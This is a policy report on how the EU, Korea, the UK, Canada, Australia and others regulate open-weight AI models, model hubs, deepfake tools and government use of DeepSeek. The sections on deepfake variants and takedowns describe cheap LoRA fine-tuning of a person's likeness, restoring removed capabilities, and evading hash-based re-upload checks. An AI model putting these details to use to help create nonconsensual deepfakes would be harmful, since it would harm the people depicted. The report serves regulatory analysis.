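Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, so it already affects the Lille firm. If the tool includes a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the firm must design it to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paul Weiss reports that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

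Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Deployers must tell people when a system is being used to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

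The guidelines favour combining marking techniques, such as visible labels and hidden metadata, because no single technique is likely to be sufficient. With an open model, which text gets marked depends on where the mark is added. If the Lille firm's software adds it after the model has written a letter, every letter sent through the product is marked, but anyone who runs the same weights without that software gets unmarked text. Marking rules can therefore make honest businesses' AI output recognisable, but a missing mark is poor evidence that a person wrote something.

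### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest counterpart to the EU's rules among the other middle powers. It regulates developers, which build AI and supply it to others, and "AI-utilising" businesses, which offer products or services that use a developer's AI. "AI-utilising business" is easy to confuse with the EU's "deployer". The Lille firm would be an AI-utilising business if it sold its tool in Seoul. A Korean employer that only used the tool in its own hiring would be a user, with almost no duties under the Act.

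A business must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. AI is high-impact if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as hiring and loan decisions. The business has to check whether its product is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the product is high-impact, the business must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as is technically possible, provide human oversight and keep records. The government's guidance gives weight to whether a person makes the final decision, so a tool that only advises a recruiter is more likely to avoid such duties than it would be in the EU.

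Under the enforcement decree, an AI-utilising business is treated as having complied if the developer has already taken the required measures and the business has not significantly changed the AI's functions. This is of little use to a business building on a foreign open model, whose developer has probably never considered Korean hiring rules. Even if the developer had taken those measures, a firm that has fine-tuned the model for a new purpose would struggle to rely on the provision.

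Korea applies separate safety duties to AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, if it also meets other criteria. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten times as many as K2 used. The strongest family of open models is therefore very probably outside Korea's safety rules, although inside the EU's.

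Foreign AI businesses without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they have total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. Downloads of weights do not fit any of these measures well, so a developer that only publishes weights could be popular in Korea without needing a representative.

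The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for failures such as not telling users that a product uses AI or not appointing a representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign company could easily afford the maximum fine. Korean firms have more reason to comply because they also face the ministry's inspections and corrective orders, and customers who ask whether a product is lawful.

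### Japan, the UK and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines and no list of high-risk uses. Under the act, businesses that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business give more detailed advice, addressing developers, providers and business users separately. Under these guidelines, a Japanese company that builds a hiring tool on K3 should check it for bias, keep records and explain its limits to customers. The company's only enforceable duties come from older laws, such as those on personal data and employment.

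The UK also has no general AI law. Since 2023 its governments have asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. Such rules would still have left most users of open models to the existing regulators.

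Those regulators have real powers. The Information Commissioner's Office audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It reported in 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. An employer whose tool disadvantages women can also be liable under the Equality Act, even if the bias came from a model trained in Beijing. Paul Weiss notes that the Information Commissioner and the communications regulator Ofcom have more recently opened formal investigations over sexualised images made with AI tools such as Grok.

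The weakness of the British approach is that nobody has to show a regulator anything before a product goes on sale. A firm building on an open model needs a data protection assessment if it handles personal data in risky ways, but it doesn't need a technical file on the model. The firm therefore avoids the Lille firm's documentation problem, but a rejected applicant may have less evidence as a result.

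Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a general law that would have regulated high-impact systems, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government chose not to revive it and had no general replacement in place a year later. Canada has been more ambitious abroad, where, according to Uuk, it has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

In Canada, the rules currently depend on the province and the industry. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen or assess applicants. Quebec's privacy law requires a business to tell people when it has made a decision about them entirely by automated means. On request, it must explain the main reasons and let them put their case to an employee. These duties apply if an insurer's claims tool rejects a claim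 in Montreal without human involvement, although the EU probably would not class the same tool as high-risk.

Federal financial supervision may affect the insurer more. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect in May 2027 and expressly includes AI. The Office expects banks and insurers to manage the risks of models they get from others as well as those they build. The insurer would therefore have to ask the Toronto firm about K3, and the Toronto firm would face much the same gaps as the one in Lille. The Office has no power over Moonshot but doesn't need it, because it can tell the insurer not to rely on a model that the insurer can't adequately assess.

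### Who pays when a product causes harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives businesses another reason to examine the open models they use. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

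The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteer or university that wrote it is not. Suppose a German firm sells an app that calculates insulin doses using a university's open model. If a fault in the model leads to an overdose, the injured person can claim from the firm. Having got the model for free does not reduce what the firm owes.

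The position is less clear for a company like Moonshot, which gives away weights but also sells access to the same model. A court might decide that the free release promotes the paid service and is therefore commercial. Moonshot could then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. According to Agent Liability EU, a website on the subject, the directive imposes joint and several liability when more than one party is responsible for the same damage, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. In practice the victim would choose the German firm, which is nearby and probably insured, and leave it to recover what it can from Moonshot in China.

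Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where that law has no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Neither test depends on training compute, so a company whose brief fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training could be liable for the resulting injuries, even if it used far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold.

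A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change the whole model slightly, so it is hard to identify an unaffected part. The modifier's best evidence would be a saved copy of the original model that makes the same mistake.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by a lack of safety updates, if providing them was within its control. If the German firm ignores a fix that a university has published for its model, the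 firm will find it difficult to blame the university.

But the directive lets people claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. An applicant whom the Lille firm's tool unfairly rejected would therefore usually have to rely on equality law, data protection law or an ordinary negligence claim. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. For the harms that hiring and insurance tools are most likely to cause, victims in the EU still depend mainly on national courts and on whatever records the provider kept.

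## Rules for model hubs, cloud hosts and tools made for abuse

Product rules work best when a business sells something to a customer who can complain. They do little for a woman whose photographs a stranger has used to fine-tune an image model, because nobody sold her anything and she may never learn who did it. But the stranger probably downloaded the original model from one website and posted the altered version on another. A government that cannot find thousands of such people can still regulate the much smaller number of businesses that store, run and distribute models. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes a supply chain for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) that starts with a few developers, model suppliers and computing companies and ends with many creators who need no programming skills.

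### What each kind of host can do

A government can regulate app stores as well as download hubs, such as Hugging Face, and inference hosts, which run models for their customers. App stores distribute finished apps, many of which connect to a model on somebody else's computers. Some companies combine these roles. Civitai, for example, is a download hub for image models that also sells image generation.

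| Measure | Download hub | Inference host | App store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a model or app | Stops new downloads from that hub | Ends all use on that service | Stops new installations |
| Check before publishing | The file, its description and sample images | Every model it offers | Every app and update |
| Identify customers | Uploaders, and downloaders if they must log in | Paying customers | App developers and account holders |
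| Filter outputs | No | Yes | No, but it can require the app to |
| Keep logs | Uploads and downloads | Prompts and answers | Installations |

Inference hosts can do the most because every request passes through their computers. Cloud hosts, which rent out computers for customers to run whatever they like, can do much less. They know who pays and how many chips each customer rents, but they normally do not look at what customers run. Hospitals and banks depend on this confidentiality.

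A government could still require cloud companies to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A Canadian version could apply to anyone renting the 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3. Police would then have a name to start from after an attack, though a careful attacker could use a false identity or rent accelerators in another country.

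Such a rule would be useless against most sexual deepfakes, because the models that produce them run on a good home computer. A government has to rely mainly on rules for the sites that distribute these models and the services that run them for people without the hardware.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of a hub

Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever uploads a model is its provider, so a hub does not take on the AI Act's duties for the models it stores. A hub's main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. The AI Act expressly leaves the DSA's liability rules in place.

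Under the DSA, a business that stores files for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly when it finds out. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything its users post. It must give people an easy way to report illegal content, decide on those reports, and explain any removal to the uploader. It must also tell the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

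A hub that makes files available to the public is also an online platform. Unless the business is small, it must handle appeals, give priority to reports from officially recognised organisations, and suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

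Suppose a woman in Lyon finds a model of herself on a hub and reports the page, explaining why it is illegal. If her report makes the illegality clear, the hub now knows about it and could become liable for leaving the file up. But it doesn't have to look for other copies on its own initiative.

It is hard to decide whether the file is illegal, because a model of her face is not an intimate image and can also produce an ordinary portrait. She could argue that the uploader broke data protection law by training on her photographs without permission, or made the model for a purpose the AI Act bans. The hub would have to judge that purpose from a name, a few tags and some sample images, all chosen by the uploader.

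An inference host would find it harder to rely on the DSA's protection, which covers information supplied by users, because the host's own computers produce the image. If the host offers image generation under its own name, it is probably the provider of an AI system and has to comply with the AI Act directly.

### Downloadable deepfake models

With most open models, regulators worry about what somebody might do with the file, but when a model has been fine-tuned to depict one real person, the altered file is itself the product. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many such variants people could download from Civitai and Hugging Face up to the end of 2024.

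The researchers first collected data on all 34,439 Civitai variants that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic images of a named person. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released the open image model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

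About 80% of the variants used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheap. The model's original weights stay fixed. For each large table of weights that they want to adjust, fine-tuners train two narrow tables whose product has the same shape, and the software adds this product to the original:

new weights = W + B × A.

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If the rank (the width of the narrow tables) is 16, B and A together contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the base model can add it. Hawkins and colleagues cite tutorials suggesting that 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and as little as 15 minutes are enough.

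For a second count, they hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion, an older family of open image models. They left out rarely downloaded files and judged from names and descriptions whether each variant was meant to depict a real person.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, deepfake variants | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
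| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, deepfake variants | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of 96% of the deepfake variants.

The study shows how available these models were, but not how people used them. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and only 77 were tagged "nude". These figures probably understate the sexual use, since Civitai banned sexual images of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The counts also leave out files shared in private groups. But one person can download dozens of variants, so the 14.9 million downloads could come from far fewer people.

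The findings about uploaders are more useful to a regulator. Just 2,804 accounts posted all the "Celebrity" variants, and one posted 975. Suspending the most active accounts would therefore be worthwhile, although about half the accounts posted only one variant each.

Enforcement also seems to have mattered more than the wording of the rules. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake model variants there, none of whose descriptions mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of children was much more effective. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material,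 and the researchers found no variants designed to depict real-looking minors. Some such variants may have been disguised, but a hub that checks uploads can evidently keep a category of model out of its public listings.

The researchers suggest that hubs enforce their existing rules, ban repeat offenders and ask for evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person. Asking for consent is attractive because the hub doesn't have to guess what the model is for. An actor who has licensed her likeness to a film studio can produce a contract, unlike a stranger with 20 photographs from Instagram. A hub would still need a way to detect when an unlabelled file depicts a real person.

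### The EU ban on abuse tools

In late December 2025, the social network X added a picture-editing feature to its chatbot, Grok. Tech Policy Press reports that large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls followed, as did investigations into X under the DSA and data protection law. The EU then used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban to the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

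The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child is identifiable. Supplying such a system in the EU is illegal in either of two cases:

- generating the material is the system's intended purpose;
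- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A website that advertises that it can "undress" people in photographs falls under the first case, unless it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown. The second covers general image generators, and the law firm Paul, Weiss advises their providers to filter training data, classify prompts and outputs, and moderate content. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A designer who makes advertisements with an image generator that has weak safeguards is not breaking the law, though the generator's provider may be.

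The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation list acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Only the first two are built into the weights, so an open-weight developer cannot ensure that others use the rest. The recitals make some allowance for this by saying that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the system was released, and they mention open-source releases as an example.

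This allowance partly addresses a concern that AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, raised before the text was final. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but warned that it could jeopardise open-source development if developers were liable for every misuse. They wanted liability to fall on providers who had failed to take reasonable precautions. If someone builds on a model and removes its safeguards, they argued, the ban should apply to that person's new system and not to the original developer.

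The final wording comes close to this position, but much depends on what "significant technical modification" means. Suppose a developer removes all nude images from its training data and publishes a model that cannot draw a realistic naked body. Someone else then restores the ability by fine-tuning the model with LoRA. If significance is measured by effort, a change that takes 15 minutes on a home computer is trivial, and hardly any open model that draws realistic people could be safe enough. But the change also trains the model on new data, which is a different kind of act from rewording a prompt. If that counts as significant, the first developer has complied and the fine-tuner is responsible for the result.

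The second reading seems better. It gives developers a reason to take precautions that still work after a model is published, whereas the first would punish them regardless of what they did. Under the second reading, authorities could still act against a developer whose model produced such images on request as soon as it was downloaded. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version could settle the question.

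People who upload deepfake variants may escape the ban for other reasons. The ban applies to AI systems, and a LoRA file without a base model or an interface is hardly a complete system. The uploader must also supply the file in the course of a commercial activity, and many give their files away. Civitai users could tip the creators of deepfake variants, but Hawkins and colleagues put the total at only about $1,500. A regulator could argue that an uploader who earns tips is acting commercially, or that the file and the hub's own image generator together form a system, though neither argument is certain to succeed.

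Someone who makes deepfakes for private purposes is not a deployer either, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law has to cover these cases. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm, but gives them until June 2027 to put it into national law.

### Enforcing the ban through platforms

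The ban affects hubs mostly indirectly. A system supplied in breach of the AI Act is illegal content under the DSA, so a hub that knows about it has to act, but the ban does not make the hub responsible for every file it stores. An inference host that runs deepfake variants for customers is in a much weaker legal position, because it supplies a working system and can filter every image.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop downloads of illegal apps. The Commission's press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, explains that people find the apps mostly through app stores, but also through search engines. The Commission did not send questions to any model hub. These priorities are sensible because the apps let people with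 no technical knowledge make the images, while the hubs mainly serve people who can run a model themselves.

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban itself, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Where an AI system is part of a very large platform, such as Grok on X, the European Commission has the powers of a market surveillance authority so it can apply both laws together.

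The first results were poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible on 2 December, when researchers at the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked them for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The one site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

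One day is too short to judge a ban, and authorities may still get the other sites blocked or removed from search results. But the early pattern is consistent with operators complying only when they have something to lose in the EU. When a site is run from outside the EU, app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment companies will probably matter more than fines on its operator.

### The British offence and the Australian standard

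The UK government has taken a narrower and harsher approach. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025 and still before the House of Lords at the start of 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

British law already punished people for possessing the images, including artificial ones. The new offence covers people found with a model built to make them but no images, and people who supply such models to others. Because possession is enough, it applies to a private copy on a home computer. It also applies even if the file isn't a complete AI system and nobody supplied it commercially, so it avoids two of the gaps in the EU ban.

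The offence is limited because prosecutors have to show what a generator was made or adapted for. This should be feasible for a LoRA file trained on abuse images, particularly if the police find the training data or messages about it. A general model such as Stable Diffusion would not qualify merely because someone could misuse it, which protects ordinary developers and users. The offence also does not cover deepfakes of adults. In December 2025, the government promised separate legislation against nudification tools.

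A strict ban on abuse images can hinder safety testing, because a tester who gets a model to produce one may be committing a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed amending the bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. The European Union's regulation makes an exception for activities that national law permits, and its recitals mention adversarial testing. Such exceptions are especially important for open models, which developers need to test before release.

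The EU is moving towards an offence like the British one. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on a reform of the law on child sexual abuse. According to the Pakistani newspaper The News, it would set a penalty of up to two years in prison for designing or adapting AI systems to produce abuse material, and for acquiring, possessing or distributing such systems. This would cover many of the uploaders and private users whom the AI Act does not cover, though again only where the material shows children.

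Australia regulates the hubs directly. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, made an industry standard that has been in force since December 2024 and names model distribution platforms as a category of service. These platforms must have terms of use that deal with child sexual exploitation and pro-terrorist material, and they must act when users break those terms. They therefore have to do more than wait for reports about individual files, but they don't have to prove that every model they store is safe. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

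The commissioner has used the standard. In November 2025, she announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after her office raised concerns that Australians were misusing models from the site. Uploaders now have to take steps to reduce the risk that people use their models to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, it risks a penalty in Australia. She also announced that a company behind several nudification services, which about 100,000 Australians a month had been visiting, had withdrawn them from Australia after a formal warning.

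The change at Hugging Face is a notable result for a middle power like Australia, which has no frontier AI developer and no hub of comparable size. The hub's terms also apply to uploaders in other countries. But Hugging Face already prohibited deepfakes without consent when the Oxford researchers found them there, so the new terms will make a difference only if the company enforces them. The nudification company's withdrawal is easier to verify but weaker, because Australians can hide their location with a virtual private network.

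### What happens after a takedown

Civitai provides the best evidence so far of what happens when a hub removes abusive models. Most of the pressure to remove them came from businesses. In the spring of 2025, card payment processors objected to some of the site's content. Civitai banned certain extreme material, stopped users from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported in May that the site had lost the processor and would pause card payments from the 23rd.

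That month, Civitai banned models of real people. It cited payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Legislation probably played a part, but the loss of card payments was the more immediate threat.

Zurich researchers Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had already studied more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They later gave 404 Media a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted after the change. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting about 5,000 models of real people and that users were re-uploading files from Civitai. Other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions in July, also because of payment processors.

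If all 5,000 came from the deleted set, about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face. Models do move between hosts, but the takedown still made these ones harder to find. The re-uploaded files had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so someone looking for a particular actress would need a guide to find them, whereas on Civitai they could have searched for her name and read reviews. The deletions therefore probably deterred casual users more than members of the groups that exchange links. Nobody has measured how many people still use the deleted models, and copies from the millions of earlier downloads still work.

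Hubs could make re-uploading harder. Civitai had recorded a SHA-256 hash for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, so Hugging Face could compare the hashes of new uploads with those of deleted models, without opening the files or guessing their purpose. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the check is easy to evade, but many of the people re-uploading files had changed only the name.

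A duty to inspect every upload for signs of abuse would probably conflict with the ban on general monitoring in the EU's Digital Services Act. A court order to remove exact copies of a particular illegal file is much easier to justify, since the EU's Court of Justice allowed a similar order against Facebook in 2019. A regulator could also encourage hubs to share their lists voluntarily, which would be cheap and affect honest users very little.

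Removing a popular general model is harder. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other users reposted their copies, and Hawkins and colleagues later counted over three million downloads a month on the hub. Many businesses and artists had lawful reasons to keep using the model. Takedowns work better for deepfake variants because fewer people want a model that depicts one particular person, and few of them will defend it publicly.

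A site can also block a country's users to avoid its law. In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act, Britain's general law on harmful online content. The block cut British users off from many harmless models as well as the abusive ones, but anyone with a virtual private network could still visit the site.

Closing a specialised service may have more lasting effects. The forum MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support. *Combatting deepfakes* describes the forum as offering models, hosting deepfakes and taking requests for images of specific people. Its members could keep their files but lost the place where they had found customers and advice.

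Payment companies and other service providers are useful to middle powers because they do business in almost every country. A government could require them to stop serving sites that a court has found illegal. This would be better than letting the companies decide, because they may also cut off lawful adult content to avoid bad publicity, and the people affected have little chance to appeal. The requirement would not affect sites that charge nothing or accept cryptocurrency.

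### DeepSeek's app and its weights

Governments can act quickly against a foreign AI service through app stores, as several did against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Its chatbot app became popular worldwide that January, shortly after the company published the weights of its R1 model.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, a day after the app disappeared from Italian app stores, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

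In Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February on the advice of the data protection regulator. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed available. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a Chinese company. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

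Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May to stop sending German users' data to China unlawfully or to withdraw the app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the DSA. The two companies then had to review her report, but it was not an order to remove the app.

R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout. This did not undermine the regulators' aim, because all three were concerned about personal data going to China, and a company that runs the weights on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing. Microsoft and Amazon had also added R1 to their cloud services by the end of January. A Korean bank could therefore keep using the model without sending personal data to China.

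The Korean case is the most encouraging of the three. A regulator with no power over DeepSeek's training or its weights got the company to change how it treated users, because DeepSeek wanted to return to the Korean app stores. This approach suits harms that come from the service, such as careless handling of data. It does nothing about harms that come from the model, because R1 has the same weak safeguards and the same bias on Chinese politics when it runs in Seoul. (Several governments also banned DeepSeek from official devices, but that only affected their own staff.)

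To keep a model's weights out of the country, a government would have to block every hub that carries them. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers have continued to download models from it through mirror sites.

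## Government procurement and bans on official use

A government can ban a model from its own offices and set conditions on the AI products it buys, even if it cannot keep the model's weights out of the country. Neither step needs a new regulator, and often neither needs a new law. If the Toronto firm wants to sell its claims product to a Canadian benefits agency, the agency can refuse to buy unless the firm discloses which model the product uses. It can also test the product and write its requirements into the contract.

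Open weights complicate government procurement because the developer often sells the agency nothing. An agency that downloads K3 has no supplier to question and no purchase contract to enforce. It can only set rules for its own staff and for the firms that host the model or build products on it.

### Official bans on DeepSeek

Governments began banning DeepSeek from official use in late January 2025, within days of its app becoming popular. Most were worried about what officials might type into a Chinese service, so the bans make more sense for the app than for the model's weights.

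Taiwan was among the first to ban DeepSeek from official use. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, the ban rests on 2019 rules about products that endanger national cybersecurity and is meant to stop data leaking abroad. It covers government agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure. The legislator Lee Yen-hsiu complained in the Taipei Times (2025) that such a broad ban could harm research and teaching. The ministry's announcement does not mention copies that run offline, so a public university that wants to study DeepSeek's R1 on its own computers can't tell whether it is allowed to.

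Australia followed on 4 February, ordering federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and prevent their use, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. Most states and territories did the same, iTnews reported in *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*.

Two of those states dealt with open weights directly. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* and a South Australian Government ruling use the same words to exempt open-source language models if the entire codebase is available for inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken suitable precautions. A hospital in Adelaide could therefore probably run R1 on its own servers. The codebase condition is unclear, however, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the code to run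 them but not its training data, and reading the code reveals little about how the weights will behave. The exemption also may not cover a copy on a commercial cloud in Melbourne, even if it sends nothing to China.

Korean ministries, including defence and trade, blocked DeepSeek on official devices in February 2025, and Australia and Taiwan also imposed bans (Fortune, 2025). Canada restricted the app on government mobile devices the same month. Belgium's federal government followed on 11 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system* describes the Belgian ban as preventive and gives the data sent to DeepSeek as the reason.

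| Government | DeepSeek's app and website | A copy on another company's cloud | A copy on the government's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia (federal), February 2025 | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Victoria and South Australia, 2025 | Banned | Possibly banned | Allowed under three conditions |
| Korea (several ministries), February 2025 | Blocked | Not covered | Not covered |
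| Canada, February 2025 | App restricted on official mobile devices | Not covered | Not covered |
| Belgium (federal), September 2025 | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| US Department of Defense, December 2025 | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A ban on one company can be written quickly, but it soon goes out of date. DeepSeek no longer makes the strongest Chinese model, and banning it doesn't stop an official from pasting a confidential letter into Moonshot's app, which also sends it to China. Australia has since moved to a standing list. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* reports that most federal bodies had until 31 October 2025 to remove everything on the government's new Deny List, and must also remove anything added later. A July 2024 direction already required them to look for signs of foreign ownership or control when they buy technology.

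### The American ban on a developer

The American defence budget law of December 2025 goes further than any of the other bans because it applies to whatever DeepSeek has developed, wherever it runs. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Department of Defense 30 days to remove such AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ban also covers DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and any company in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. The secretary of defence can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

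For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the secretary to consider a ban, so K3 was not banned automatically. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describes companies based in China as already covered, but the law leaves that decision to the secretary.

The law also covers "successor" AI, a term that Freshfields expects to cause difficulty. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions censored in China. Under a literal reading, it is unclear whether the law bans this version, because Perplexity made it but DeepSeek did nearly all the training. The same reading clearly bans the versions of Meta's Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers, even though their weights are mostly American work.

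American states have mostly banned the DeepSeek app from official devices. Texas did so at the end of January 2025, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). By March, Virginia and New York had similar bans and Commerce Department bureaus were also banning DeepSeek, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. She adds that a ban on downloads might not be lawful in the United States.

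### Conditions in a contract

Bans are the crudest way for a customer to use its position. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the American federal government, tried something more detailed in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to:

- disclose every AI system they use within 30 days of winning the contract;
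- use only American AI, without foreign components;
- keep government data on agreed premises and never train models on it;
- report security incidents within 72 hours;
- make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days to try a major new version before the old one disappears;
- report any change that weakens safeguards or increases bias within seven days of identifying it;
- let the government run its own tests at any time.

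A middle power could copy nearly all of this, apart from the nationality rule. An agency that keeps its own copy of a model's open weights already controls updates and testing, but the contractor, rather than Moonshot, would have to report incidents.

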